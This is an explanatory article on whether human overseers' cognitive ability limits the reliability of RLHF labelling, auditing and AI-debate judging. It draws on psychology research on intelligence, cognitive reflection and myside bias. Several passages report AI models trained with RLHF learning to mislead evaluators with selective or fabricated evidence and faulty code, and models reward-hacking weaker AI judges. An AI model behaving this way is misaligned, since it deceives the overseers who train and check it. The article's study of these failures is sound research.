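# Does human overseers' cognitive ability limit the reliability of feedback and debate judging?

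## What human overseers do and how their reliability is measured

An overseer is a person whose verdicts developers use to train an AI system or to check or approve its output. Overseers include crowd workers who take small jobs online, professionals such as programmers and psychiatrists, and ordinary users who click on the better of two chatbot answers. Training passes on their mistakes as well as their good judgement. Researchers in AI safety and psychology therefore want to know how reliable these verdicts are, and whether overseers' intelligence, thinking habits and learned reasoning skills limit that reliability.

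*AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, argues that human judgement enters at every stage of alignment work. People curate training data, state preferences, audit finished systems and monitor them as they carry out tasks. The paper lists five bottlenecks in human supervision: biased and context-sensitive judgement, contested values, limited attention and throughput, limited counterfactual reasoning, and verification that requires more expertise than the overseer has. Only some of these concern cognitive ability. Very clever people also disagree about values, and throughput depends largely on how many hours people can work.

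### How verdicts enter training and checking

The commonest job is preference labelling. An overseer reads a prompt and two or more AI answers and chooses the best. The choices feed a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, divide into three stages. People compare pairs of responses, a separate "reward model" learns to predict their choices, and developers then fine-tune the AI system to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. In its usual form the reward model gives each answer a number r, and training adjusts the numbers until this formula fits the recorded choices as closely as possible:

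P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

When the reward model gives answers A and B equal scores, it predicts that overseers are equally likely to choose either. When A scores one point higher, it predicts that they will choose A about 73% of the time. The model saves labour because people judge only a limited set of pairs, and it can then score any number of new answers without anyone reading them.

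Other overseers look for errors directly. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether an AI-written program solved a given problem. They could write test cases and run the code. In a pilot, they wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program, all of them simple. Auditing is a harder form of this task. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes auditors who may have to catch rare failures in unfamiliar code when nearly all the AI work they review is fine.

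In a third arrangement, the overseer judges arguments. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed in *AI safety via debate* that two AI systems take turns making short statements for opposing answers, and that a human judge then decide which one gave the most true and useful information. The proposal assumes that false claims are harder to defend than true ones when an opponent is looking for the flaws. Debate formats vary. In the experiments of *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), for instance, debaters quoted evidence and the judge could question them between turns.

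Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI adviser argues for a single answer. They normally assign the adviser the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agrees with it scores 50%. In "open consultancy" the adviser chooses its own answer. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) prefer this version in *Confirmation bias* because it is closer to real use, where the overseer knows the AI is usually but not always right. It is also a harder test, because if the adviser is right on 75% of questions, a judge who always agrees scores 75%, so careful judges have to score above that.

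Some verdicts in training come from AI systems rather than people. A single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens (the word fragments that AI systems process). In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton of Google DeepMind argue that it is hopelessly impractical for people to judge such attempts quickly. They expect current AI systems to judge the next generation during training, while people design the procedure's rules, audit its results and revise it. Each human verdict would then affect far more behaviour, but the overseer would see less of that behaviour directly.

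### When the AI knows more than the overseer

An overseer who knows the subject can check an answer against memory, but this is becoming less feasible. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a proposal by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues for a 2026 workshop, notes that AI systems increasingly exceed human performance in fields such as competition mathematics and coding. Scalable oversight is the resulting problem of finding methods that let a weaker overseer correctly judge the work of a more capable AI. UK AISI describes the general strategy as reducing hard problems to easier ones that humans can judge reliably. For example, an AI assistant might point out flaws. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), AI critiques help people find flaws in summaries and code, though the critics sometimes invent problems.

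It is unsettled whether the easier problems are easy enough for human overseers. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of deciding how much evidence one experiment provides about whether an AI is secretly scheming. Experts may still disagree about this, even though it is only a small part of a safety assessment.

Recchia and colleagues expect overseers to defer too readily when they believe that an AI knows more than they do. This is automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's answer and neglecting evidence against it. Their reanalysis of an earlier experiment gives this concern some support. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people talking to a chatbot answered hard questions better than either the people or the chatbot alone. The reanalysis found that part of the gain probably came from participants who knew things the model did not. A participant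 could answer what they knew, accept the chatbot's word on the rest, and outperform both the chatbot and people working alone without evaluating an argument. On the factual questions, participants who went beyond a single exchange with the chatbot were less likely to answer correctly. As AI knowledge grows, people know fewer things that the model does not, and overseers have to depend more on skill in weighing claims that they cannot check from memory.

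### Accuracy, agreement, calibration and systematic error

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the truth. Measuring it requires questions with known answers, which is why many oversight experiments use exam questions, programs with thorough tests, or detective stories. It is also useful to measure the false positive rate, which is how often overseers approve a wrong answer. When a verdict concerns values, accuracy may have no clear meaning until people agree on what they are measuring. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of the word "helpful", which one labeller reads as informative and another as emotionally supportive. Each labeller can be consistent and still measure a different quality from the one the developer wanted.

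Agreement is the extent to which different overseers give the same verdict. Statisticians usually correct it for chance. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is roughly the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers rather than between the scorers. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and negative when people disagree more than chance would predict. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists scored 360 AI responses to mental-health prompts on eight factors. The ICC ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, below a common minimum of 0.40, and alpha was −0.203 on one factor. The researchers used interviews to trace the disagreement to different clinical philosophies, such as putting safety first or keeping the patient engaged. The psychiatrists were trained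 and shared a scoring guide, so their low agreement doesn't prove that they lacked ability.

High agreement between overseers does not prove that they are accurate. Suppose two overseers agree on 80% of a set of two-option questions. On the other 20%, exactly one of them is right. Their average accuracy could then be 90%, if they are right whenever they agree, or 10%, if they are wrong whenever they agree. Wen and colleagues found a milder case in their programming task, where evaluators' verdicts correlated at 0.63 with one another but only at 0.49 with whether the program worked. The evaluators shared some wrong ideas about what a correct program looks like.

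Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. A well-calibrated overseer is right on 80% of the verdicts that they give with 80% confidence. It matters because a developer can discard doubtful verdicts or give them less weight, provided that the doubts fall in the right places. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people on claims about little-known science and technology. Among those who judged after reading a debate, 61.3% of all verdicts were correct, and 75.0% of those with a confidence of 85 or more out of 100. So confidence carried information, but the most confident judges still erred one time in four, and keeping only their verdicts meant throwing away almost three-quarters of the data. (The scale ran from "not at all" to "extremely" confident and did not ask for a probability,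 so it is only a rough test of calibration.)

Systematic error goes in the same direction across people or occasions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives two examples from preference data: longer answers look more helpful, and raters prefer fluent wrong answers to correct ones. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 369 participants in which AI debaters argued over who committed the crime in a detective story. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches to add jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or an early anchoring claim. Participants' verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, whether it was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. The researchers had kept only rewrites that swayed at least one AI judge, so the figure measures the effect of selected manipulations, not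 everyday rhetoric.

Random error and systematic error respond very differently to extra overseers. Take eleven people who answer a two-option question independently, each with probability p of being right. The majority is right when at least six of them are, and the chance of that is

Σ C(11, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(11−k), summed from k = 6 to k = 11,

where C(11, k) counts the ways to choose which k people are right. With p = 0.60 the sum is about 0.75. Eleven mediocre overseers make one fairly good one, and 101 of them would be right about 98% of the time. Now suppose that some questions contain a misleading cue, say a confident tone on the wrong side, which lowers each person to p = 0.45. The majority is right only about 37% of the time, and with 101 people the figure falls to roughly 16%. Voting amplifies whichever way the individuals lean.

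An overall score can hide the harm that majority voting does on misleading questions. If 30% of the questions carry the misleading cue, a single overseer is right 55.5% of the time across the whole set, and a majority of eleven is right about 64% of the time. Carro and colleagues found something close to the harmful case when they recruited people so that about half began with a false general belief about the topic. Before anyone read a debate, majority votes in small groups were right only 43% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

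### The argument that ability limits reliability

The case for worrying about overseers' ability has three premises:

1. AI systems learn or exploit the systematic errors in overseers' verdicts.
2. More able overseers make fewer such errors.
3. Oversight tasks demand more ability than overseers have.

If all three hold, ability limits how reliable oversight can be.

The first premise has the firmest support. Part of it follows from the reward-model formula. If two answers are equally good and overseers choose the longer one 60% of the time, the reward model fits those choices best by giving the extra length a bonus of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points. Purely random errors create no such bonus. They weaken the signal by pulling choices towards 50%, which shrinks the gaps between scores.

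Training pushes an AI system towards whatever earns a high reward. Wen and colleagues distinguish what developers want, what hurried evaluators approve, and an automatic score that approximates the evaluators' approval. After they trained models on the automatic score, human evaluators' approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points depending on the task, while correctness barely changed. On reading-comprehension questions, with one of the two automatic scores they tried, evaluators' error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, and their false positive rate from 41.0% to 65.1%. The trained models had learned to defend wrong answers with selective or fabricated evidence, and to write faulty programs that still passed the evaluators' simple tests.

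AI judges are vulnerable in the same way. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker AI as judge. The judge's scores kept rising after the model's real accuracy had begun to fall. Adding an opposing critic reduced the problem, and it developed faster with a weaker judge. That last result gives some support to the second premise, but only for AI judges. Brown-Cohen and Kenton hypothesise that strong optimisation against any fixed judge, however intelligent, will find flaws to exploit. If they are right, more capable overseers would slow the exploitation but not end it.

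The second and third premises are empirical, and they may hold for some tasks and fail for others. Errors can have causes other than limited ability. In the reading task of Wen and colleagues, evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a passage of some 5,000 tokens, which is far too long to read in that time. The answer key came from people who had no time limit. The evaluators' mistakes therefore reflect the time limit as much as their ability, and cleverer evaluators might have done little better in the same three minutes. Trusting fluent prose could also be as common among clever people as among others, in which case the second premise would fail for that error. Whether the third premise holds depends on the task. Almost anyone can choose the politer of two replies, but most overseers may be unable to find the one false step in a long proof, however much time they have.

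## Intelligence, thinking dispositions and learned reasoning rules

Whether abler overseers make fewer errors depends partly on what "able" means. The phrase "good thinker" covers three things that the psychologist Keith Stanovich and his colleagues distinguish. Cognitive ability is the capacity to hold several pieces of information in mind, work through them and reach a result. A thinking disposition is the tendency to use that capacity, for instance by looking for contrary evidence before deciding. Mindware is the learned material that people use to reason. *Mindware* gives Stanovich's definition, which covers the "rules, knowledge, procedures, and strategies" that a person can retrieve from memory.

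To check an AI-written program, an overseer must keep track of several variables at once (ability), take the trouble to try an unusual input (disposition), and know that empty lists often break programs (mindware). An overseer with only two of these may approve a faulty program.

Stanovich assigns ability to an "algorithmic mind" and dispositions to a "reflective mind" that directs it. Both work on top of fast, automatic processes. According to Evans and Stanovich (2013), these processes supply a default answer, which a person may then revise through slower, effortful thinking.

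IQ tests measure ability and little else. Visser (2009), in *Interview with Keith Stanovich*, reports Stanovich's complaint that they omit thinking styles and skills that matter a great deal in ordinary life. Their design explains the gap. Stanovich (2020) points out in *Overcoming Miserly Processing* that anyone who sits an IQ test can tell that the problems need hard thought. Biased judgements tend to happen when nothing signals that need.

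### How a tempting wrong answer gets through

To avoid giving a tempting wrong answer, a person has to notice that it conflicts with something else they know, suppress it, know a rule that yields a better answer, and apply that rule correctly. Stanovich uses "override" to cover both suppressing the first answer and applying the rule. In the bat-and-ball problem, the usual example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, and the person has to work out the ball's price.

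Most people think at once of 10 cents. But the bat would then cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. If the ball costs x dollars,

x + (x + 1.00) = 1.10, so 2x = 0.10 and x = 0.05.

People can fail at any of the steps. One person never checks whether 10 cents fits. Another adds up the prices, gets $1.20, and writes 10 cents anyway because it feels right. A third rejects 10 cents but doesn't see how to turn "$1.00 more" into an equation. A fourth sets up the equation, reaches 2x = 0.10, and forgets to halve. That mistake also gives 10 cents, so you can't tell from a wrong answer which step failed.

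Meyer and Frederick (2023) tried to separate the reasons people fail the bat-and-ball problem in 59 studies with 72,310 participants. In some versions, they told people that the answer was not 10 cents. This helped those who had merely been hasty and raised the share of correct answers by roughly 16 to 23 percentage points, but many people still got the problem wrong, and in some studies most did. In another version, with prices of $110 and $100, they told people that the answer was $5. According to Marginal Revolution's *The Bat the Ball and the Hopeless* (2023), 23% still answered incorrectly. Some of them can hardly have read the sentence, but Meyer puts more weight on attachment to the first answer. He told CUHK Business School that initial conclusions "can be very sticky" even when simple logic contradicts them.

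Noticing a conflict also depends on mindware, the reasoning rules a person has learned. Stanovich places each rule on a scale from absent to automatic. If the rule is absent, nothing conflicts with the person's first answer. Someone who has never learned that tests for rare diseases produce many false alarms can't notice that they have ignored the disease's rarity. In the middle of the scale, the person knows the rule but needs effort to apply it against a strong first impression.

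Stanovich's example of that struggle is the biologist Stephen Jay Gould's reaction to the "Linda problem". The problem describes a woman with a history of political activism and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is also an active feminist. The second option can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Gould knew this but still felt that the description ruled out her being just a bank teller.

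At the top of Stanovich's scale, people have practised a rule so much that the right answer comes to them first, and they have no wrong answer to suppress. In Thompson's experiments, people with higher intelligence scores were more likely to be right even with their first, quick answer. This complicates the usual explanation of why intelligence helps, described in Thompson (2018), that ability lets people suppress the first answer, represent the problem in another way and carry out the logic. Burič used people's quick answers to neutral problems to measure how well they had automated the relevant rules, and found that this measure was related to their accuracy on problems with a misleading cue. So some able people avoid errors because the wrong answer never tempts them, and they may lose that advantage on unfamiliar material.

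There is also some evidence that general ability, thinking dispositions and learned reasoning rules help only in combination. Klaczynski (2014), in *Heuristics and biases*, gave 216 undergraduates probability problems in which a vivid description or a large number pointed to the wrong answer. Skill with numbers was associated with better answers only among students who also scored relatively high on both general ability and thinking dispositions. Among students who scored low on thinking dispositions, neither ability nor number skill made a detectable difference. If overseers are similar, teaching probability to people who are disinclined to use it would achieve little. However, 216 students is a small sample for detecting an interaction among three measures, so the result needs to be replicated.

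### How psychologists measure the ingredients

Tests of fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about new problems, use puzzles that require little learned knowledge. Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, used three timed tests. People chose the shape that completed a 3 × 3 pattern, continued number sequences, and picked the group of letters that didn't fit with the others. For example, THIK is the odd one out among NLIK, PLIK, QLIK, THIK and VLIK because it has no L. The researchers tested working memory separately, for example by having people remember letters while solving equations. They also tested attention control, the ability to keep to a goal despite distraction. In one task, people had to look away from a flashing asterisk to catch a letter on the other side of the screen.

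Numeracy tests measure one kind of mindware. One question in the Berlin Numeracy Test is how many times, on average, a five-sided die will show an odd number in 50 throws. Three of the five faces are odd, so the answer is 30. The cognitive reflection test (CRT) also poses short number problems, but each has a tempting wrong answer. The original version has three items, including the bat-and-ball problem. *A reflection on cognitive reflection* (Erceg, Galić and Ružojčić, 2020) used ten items. In one of them, the tall members of an athletics team are three times as likely as the short members to win a medal, and the team has won 60 medals. Many people say that the short members won 20, but the three-to-one ratio means they won 15 and the tall members won 45.

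Researchers usually measure thinking dispositions with questionnaires. Stanovich and Toplak (2023), in *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement*, recommend a 13-statement scale for actively open-minded thinking (AOT), the disposition to consider other views and contrary evidence and to delay conclusions. People rate their agreement from 1 to 6 with statements such as "Changing your mind is a sign of weakness", where disagreeing gives a higher score. Need-for-cognition scales instead measure how much a person values complex thinking and intellectual challenge. A person can score high on need for cognition and low on AOT, for example if they love puzzles but never question their own opinions.

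The most ambitious instrument is the Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking (CART), which Stanovich and Toplak developed with Richard West. Its 20 subtests cover topics from probabilistic reasoning to overconfidence, and they score people on their performance. One of four supplementary questionnaires measures actively open-minded thinking (AOT). Stanovich and Toplak keep it out of the main score because more AOT isn't always better, whereas more accurate reasoning is.

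### Reflection or numeracy?

Researchers disagree about what the CRT measures. Shane Frederick, who introduced it in 2005, thought that anyone who caught the error had practically solved the problem, so the score would show whether people check their intuitions. Toplak, West and Stanovich take a similar view in *The Cognitive Reflection Test as a predictor of performance on heuristics-and-biases tasks*. They found that CRT scores helped predict resistance to biases even after they controlled for cognitive ability. They regard the test as an especially good measure of "miserly" thinking, the tendency to settle for the answer that takes the least effort, because it measures performance rather than self-reports.

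However, the arithmetic is harder than Frederick assumed. Sinayev and Peters (2015), in *Cognitive reflection vs. calculation in decision making*, describe an earlier experiment with a problem of the same form but no tempting answer: a banana and a bagel cost 37 cents, and the banana costs 13 cents more. It found that 58% of people got such problems wrong. Sinayev and Peters therefore split CRT performance into two parts. "Reflection" is the share of a person's answers that avoid the tempting error, and "calculation" is the share of those remaining answers that are correct. It follows that

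share correct = reflection × calculation.

Two people can get the same ordinary CRT score for different reasons. Suppose each solves two problems out of five. The first gives the tempting answer on the other three, so their reflection score is 0.4 and their calculation score is 1. The second never gives the tempting answer but makes three other mistakes, so their reflection score is 1 and their calculation score is 0.4. The first needs a reminder to check, while the second needs help with algebra.

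Sinayev and Peters then tested which part predicted good decisions. Calculation did, as did a separate numeracy test, and reflection added nothing. Their first study, of 1,413 people in the United States, measured how consistently people estimated the chances of everyday events. This was a fairly easy test for their view, since they had chosen an outcome they expected calculation to predict. The second study reached the same conclusion using people's financial histories and choices between real rewards. However, the method counts every tempting answer as a failure to check. Many of Meyer and Frederick's participants still failed after a hint that 10 cents was wrong, so the reflection score probably includes some failures of calculation.

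Erceg and colleagues tested 506 students at the University of Zagreb and found support for the view that the CRT measures numeracy. They estimated that the CRT and the Berlin Numeracy Test would correlate at .93 if neither contained measurement error, where 1 means that two measures rank people identically. A model in which both tests measure a single trait fitted the data as well as one in which they measure two. CRT items with more tempting wrong answers were no better at measuring that trait. Syllogisms with believable but invalid conclusions also tempt people to answer wrongly, but they don't use numbers. Scores on these syllogisms hardly correlated with resistance to biases after accounting for numeracy.

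An earlier study by Campitelli and Gerrans compared statistical models and found strong evidence for the opposite conclusion, that the CRT measured more than mathematical ability. When Erceg and colleagues fitted the same models to their data, the purely mathematical one fit best. The students in Erceg's sample may have been numerate enough to solve the items without much reflection, which would make reflection look less important than it is in the wider population.

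Erceg and colleagues think the CRT measures more than arithmetic, because both tests also reward people who are careful from the start and willing to trade speed for accuracy. But the evidence counts against the idea that the tempting answers make the CRT special. A developer who recruits overseers with high CRT scores will probably get numerate and careful people. The scores are much weaker evidence that these people will resist a temptation unrelated to numbers, such as a fluent but mistaken explanation.

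### The trouble with asking people how they think

Questionnaires rely on people's descriptions of themselves, which can be inaccurate. Many people recognise biases in others but miss them in their own thinking, and a job applicant can easily see which answers look good. Stanovich and Toplak also found a flaw in some of their own statements for measuring actively open-minded thinking (AOT), which were about revising "beliefs" in response to new evidence. A religious person may take "beliefs" to mean their faith, while a secular person may think of something trivial, such as which cola tastes better, and so find it easier to agree. When researchers replaced "belief" with "opinion", the correlation between AOT and religious belief shrank from −.42 to −.20. Stanovich and Toplak, who describe themselves as secularists, suspect that they would have spotted the problem sooner if it had made secular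 people look closed-minded.

Even so, AOT scores predict performance. They were correlated with all 20 subtests of the CART, and on 17 they improved on predictions from cognitive ability alone. The improvement can be small. Burgoyne and colleagues cite a study in which a combined measure of thinking dispositions explained 3% of the differences in rational thinking after the researchers had accounted for scores on the SAT, a US college entrance test. However, the AOT doesn't predict how well people avoid myside bias, even though that is what its statements describe.

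### Whether rationality is a separate trait

If dispositions and mindware matter as well as intelligence, scores on tests of bias should correlate with intelligence, but not perfectly. Burgoyne and colleagues tested this in 331 people aged 18 to 35, about half of whom had attended college. Participants took ten tests of cognitive ability and four of rationality. One rationality test used problems like the one about Linda, and another asked which two cards to turn over to find out whether a rule was false. The other two tested the use of base rates, meaning how common something is in a group. In the stereotype version, people judged which group a person belonged to when the description suggested one group but nearly everyone in the sample belonged to the other. In the medical version, people estimated, for example, the chance that a patient has skin cancer after a positive result, when 1%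 of people have the disease and the test is right 99.5% of the time. The correct answer is about 67%.

Surprisingly, people who did better on the other tests gave answers further from the truth on the medical problems, as Stanovich and West had also found in 1998. The researchers left these problems out and looked for a common "rationality factor" behind the other three tests. The factor they found was mostly about probability. It accounted for 74% of the differences in scores on the Linda-type problems, 33% on the stereotype problems and only 11% on the card problems. Leaving out the medical problems also makes rationality look more unified than it was across all four tests.

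With measurement error removed, the rationality factor correlated .54 with general intelligence and .56 with fluid intelligence. A model that treated rationality and general intelligence as the same thing fitted the data significantly worse. The three rationality tests also had something in common that general intelligence didn't explain. This could be a shared disposition, shared knowledge of probability or a shared question format. Burgoyne and colleagues didn't measure dispositions, so they couldn't tell which.

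Attention control explained part of the link. When the researchers controlled for it, the correlation between rationality and working memory fell from .44 to a non-significant .10, and the correlation with fluid intelligence fell from .56 to .32. This fits the idea that people need controlled attention to hold back a first answer. But attention control and fluid intelligence were almost indistinguishable at first, with a correlation of .93, and the researchers had to drop one of the attention tests to separate them. So it would be premature to screen overseers for attention control on the assumption that it is the cause of good reasoning.

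*Normative responding on cognitive bias tasks*, by Erceg, Galić and Bubić, reports two further studies that used more varied tasks. Both again found a single factor, but a weaker one. It accounted for only 12% of the differences in task performance in the first study and 22% in the second. Numeracy and actively open-minded thinking (AOT) together explained most of the factor itself, 61% in the first study and 75% in the second. On this evidence, the tasks have little in common, and what they share is mainly skill with numbers and a habit of open-minded thinking.

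The two teams agree that intelligence doesn't fully explain resistance to bias, but they differ over how much of a general trait remains. The result also depends on the tests. Burgoyne and colleagues report that total scores on the 20-part CART correlated .695 with a short test of vocabulary and analogies, well above the .54 they found themselves. The British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss* reports that some individual biases have almost no relation to intelligence in student samples. We can therefore infer rather little from a single "rationality score" about how an overseer will handle one particular bias.

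### What a correlation of .54 means for choosing people

Squaring .54 gives about .29, so intelligence and rationality share 29% of their variation. For choosing between people, a different calculation is more useful. If both traits follow a bell curve and have a correlation of r, the chance that the more intelligent of two randomly chosen people is also the more rational is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π,

with the arcsine in radians. For r = .54 this comes to about 68%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Someone who is more intelligent than 84% of people is, on the best guess, more rational than about 71%, but has roughly a one-in-four chance of being below average in rationality.

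Selecting people by intelligence works better for groups than for individuals, because exceptions partly cancel out. If a developer took the most intelligent tenth of a large pool, the group's average rationality would be about 0.95 standard deviations above the pool's average, or around the 83rd percentile, though many of its members would still reason poorly.

Real selection would do worse than this, because developers have only test scores, which measure traits with error. In the data of Burgoyne and colleagues, the pattern-completion test correlated .39 with the Linda-type problems and .19 with the card problems. At .39, the higher scorer of two people is the better reasoner about 63% of the time, and the gain from taking the top tenth falls to about 0.68 standard deviations. The gain would probably be smaller still among applicants who all have good degrees, because they differ less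 in intelligence. A company hiring hundreds of labellers could still expect an intelligence test to raise their average performance on problems like these, but a company choosing a single auditor would learn much less from it.

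## Which biases intelligence and dispositions protect against

A correlation of .54 between intelligence and a bundle of rationality tests does not show which errors intelligent people avoid, and this varies a great deal from one bias to another. Stanovich and West (2008), in *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability*, ran seven studies and found that many of the best-known biases were uncorrelated with cognitive ability. In a further experiment, they found four biases that people with higher cognitive ability tended to avoid. Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, later retested some of the same biases on 404 adult citizens of Canada or the US. The table compares the results, with a dash where the later study did not cover a bias.

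| Bias | What goes wrong | Weaker in abler people, 2008? | Weaker in abler people, 2022? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | An irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it | No | Yes |
| Outcome bias | A decision looks worse because it happened to turn out badly | No | Yes |
| Conjunction effect | A detailed description seems likelier than a broader one that includes it | No | No |
| Framing | People choose differently when the same outcome is worded as a gain or a loss | No | – |
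| Sunk-cost effect | People carry on with a failing project because of what they have already spent | No | – |
| Myside bias | People judge evidence in favour of what they already believe | No | – |
| Belief bias | An argument seems valid because its conclusion is true | Yes | Yes |
| Denominator neglect | Eight chances in 100 seem better than one in 10 | Yes | – |
| Matching on the four-card task | People check the cards that a rule mentions, not the ones that could break it | Yes | – |
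| Probability matching | People spread their bets when they should always back the likelier result | Yes | – |

For each of the four biases that people with higher cognitive ability avoided in the 2008 research, a rule or calculation can show the error. If a die has four red faces and two green ones, always betting on red wins two-thirds of the time, while betting on red two-thirds of the time and on green one-third wins only 4/9 + 1/9, or 5/9. In the four-card task, people might test the rule that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other, using cards that show A, K, 8 and 5. Many people turn over A and 8 because the rule mentions vowels and even numbers, but only A and 5 could prove it false.

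Mandel and colleagues call their results a partial replication, with anchoring as the exception, but the agreement may be weaker than that. They say Stanovich and West had linked outcome bias to ability, whereas Stanovich and West's own summary lists it among the biases with no link. By that summary, the new results differ from the original ones for two of the four retested biases, anchoring and outcome bias. The anchoring result is the less certain of the two because it comes from a single question and has a p-value of .03.

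### Seeing one version or both

Researchers can measure a framing effect by showing everyone both wordings of a problem and seeing whose answers change. They can also show the "gain" wording to one group and the "loss" wording to another, then compare the groups' average answers. The second design doesn't produce a bias score for each person, so researchers test whether the gap between the groups is smaller among people with higher cognitive ability.

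Stanovich and West explain in their article for the British Psychological Society that many of their null results come from experiments in which each person saw only one version of a problem. In the Linda problem, people who see "bank teller" beside "bank teller and active feminist" have a chance to notice that the first includes the second. Scores on Linda-type problems correlated .39 with scores on a pattern-completion test in Burgoyne and colleagues' data. If one group rates only the first description and another group only the second, nobody sees the conflict, so higher ability can't help anyone notice it.

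An overseer who scores AI answers one at a time may be in the same position, because they never find out what score they would have given to the same content in plainer prose.

Even where ability helps, the effect is small. Stanovich and West put its correlation with performance on a range of probability and scientific-reasoning tasks at about .20 to .35. By the formula in the previous section, the abler of two people would have a 56% to 61% chance of being the better reasoner.

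People with higher cognitive ability seem more likely to consider how often the evidence would turn up if the hypothesis were false. Stanovich and West (1998), in *Who uses base rates and P(D/~H)?*, tested more than 900 people and found that those who considered this, and adjusted their estimates properly, scored higher on ability tests and relied less on their prior beliefs when judging whether two things were related. An overseer needs to consider this too when an AI-written program passes its tests. If 90% of correct programs and 60% of faulty ones would pass, a pass multiplies the odds that the program is correct by only 1.5 (0.9/0.6).

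### Favouring one's own side

Myside bias is the most thoroughly studied of the biases that ability doesn't reduce. *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* (Stanovich, West and Toplak, 2013) reviews experiments with several designs.

In some studies, people wrote down arguments for and against a proposal, such as letting people sell their organs. They produced more arguments for their own side, and this bias was as strong in people with higher cognitive ability as in others. Perkins and colleagues had found earlier that more intelligent people thought of more arguments overall, but that intelligence was much less strongly related to the number of arguments they thought of against their own position.

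Klaczynski and colleagues gave people descriptions of flawed experiments, some that supported the reader's opinion and some that contradicted it. People with higher verbal ability wrote better critiques of both kinds. But everyone was harsher on the experiments that contradicted their opinion, and verbal ability did not reduce this double standard.

Another study design closely resembles the work of a person overseeing an AI. Participants graded the reasoning of students who had thought aloud about abortion. Experts had judged the arguments on the two sides to be about equally strong, yet participants gave better grades to the side they agreed with. Participants with higher IQs were just as biased.

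Stanovich and West also looked at 15 beliefs that people might hold because of who they were. Smokers, for example, were less likely than others to accept that second-hand smoke is harmful, and people who had voted for George W. Bush were more likely to think that invading Iraq had made Americans safer from terrorists. The researchers split a large group of students in half by cognitive ability. The bias was no smaller in the abler half on any of the 15 beliefs.

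In the best-known experiment, one group of participants read that a particular German car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash, and that the United States was considering a ban on its sale. A second group read the same about the Ford Explorer, an American car, with Germany considering the ban. Both groups were given the Ford Explorer's real figure. The ban was favoured by 78.4% of the first group but only 51.4% of the second. When asked whether the car should be allowed on the streets like other cars, 73.7% of the first group and 39.2% of the second said no. Participants above the median in intelligence were as biased as those below it.

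National loyalty may explain only part of the gap between the two versions of the car story, because the versions differ in more than nationality. One names a familiar model and the other doesn't, and some participants may have felt that German road safety was not their concern. Participants with higher cognitive ability showed the gap too, whatever its cause.

These studies measure the gap between how people treat arguments for and against their own side, which is different from their error rate. Suppose one overseer correctly judges 70% of the arguments for their own side and 60% of those against it, while a more able overseer correctly judges 90% and 80%. Both have a gap of ten percentage points, but if they see equal numbers of each kind of argument, the first is wrong 35% of the time and the second 15%. Klaczynski found a similar pattern, with ability improving people's critiques without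 making them fairer. A developer who recruited more able overseers could therefore expect fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones might favour the overseers' opinions just as much.

### Why a warning might matter

Belief bias looks like a close relative of myside bias, so it is odd that ability reduces one and leaves the other alone. Stanovich, West and Toplak think that the explanation lies in the instructions. A typical test of belief bias uses an argument such as this:

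- All things that are smoked are good for the health.
- Cigarettes are smoked.
- Therefore, cigarettes are good for the health.

The conclusion is false, but it follows from the premises. The instructions stress that people should suppose the premises are true, even if they seem false. This requires people to decouple, which means setting their own beliefs aside while they work through the argument. Decoupling takes mental effort, and people with greater cognitive ability can sustain it for longer.

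The instructions for grading the abortion arguments contained no such warning. They described the issue, explained that the students had been asked to reason well, and supplied a grading scale. The proposed explanation is that abler participants could set their views aside but had no reason to think they should. Stanovich and his colleagues add that people seldom get this warning in real life, except in a courtroom.

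The explanation is plausible, but the comparison behind it doesn't isolate the effect of the instructions, because syllogisms about cigarettes and essays about abortion also differ in format and in how much people care about the topic. Stanovich and Toplak put more weight on how much people care. They distinguish "testable" beliefs, which observation can settle, from "distal" beliefs, which express values or a general view of the world. For example, the belief that health care is the second-largest item in the US federal budget is testable, while the belief that Americans spend too much on health care is distal. Belief bias involves testable beliefs, and myside bias involves distal beliefs that have become convictions.

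Stanovich and Toplak illustrate the difference with an imaginary planet. You would readily accept being told that roses there are always brown, but you would argue if told that left-handed people there are morally inferior.

These two explanations imply different effects of warnings. If people show myside bias because nothing alerts them to it, a clear instruction should help, and it should help more able people most. If their convictions overwhelm them even when they notice the conflict, an instruction may do little.

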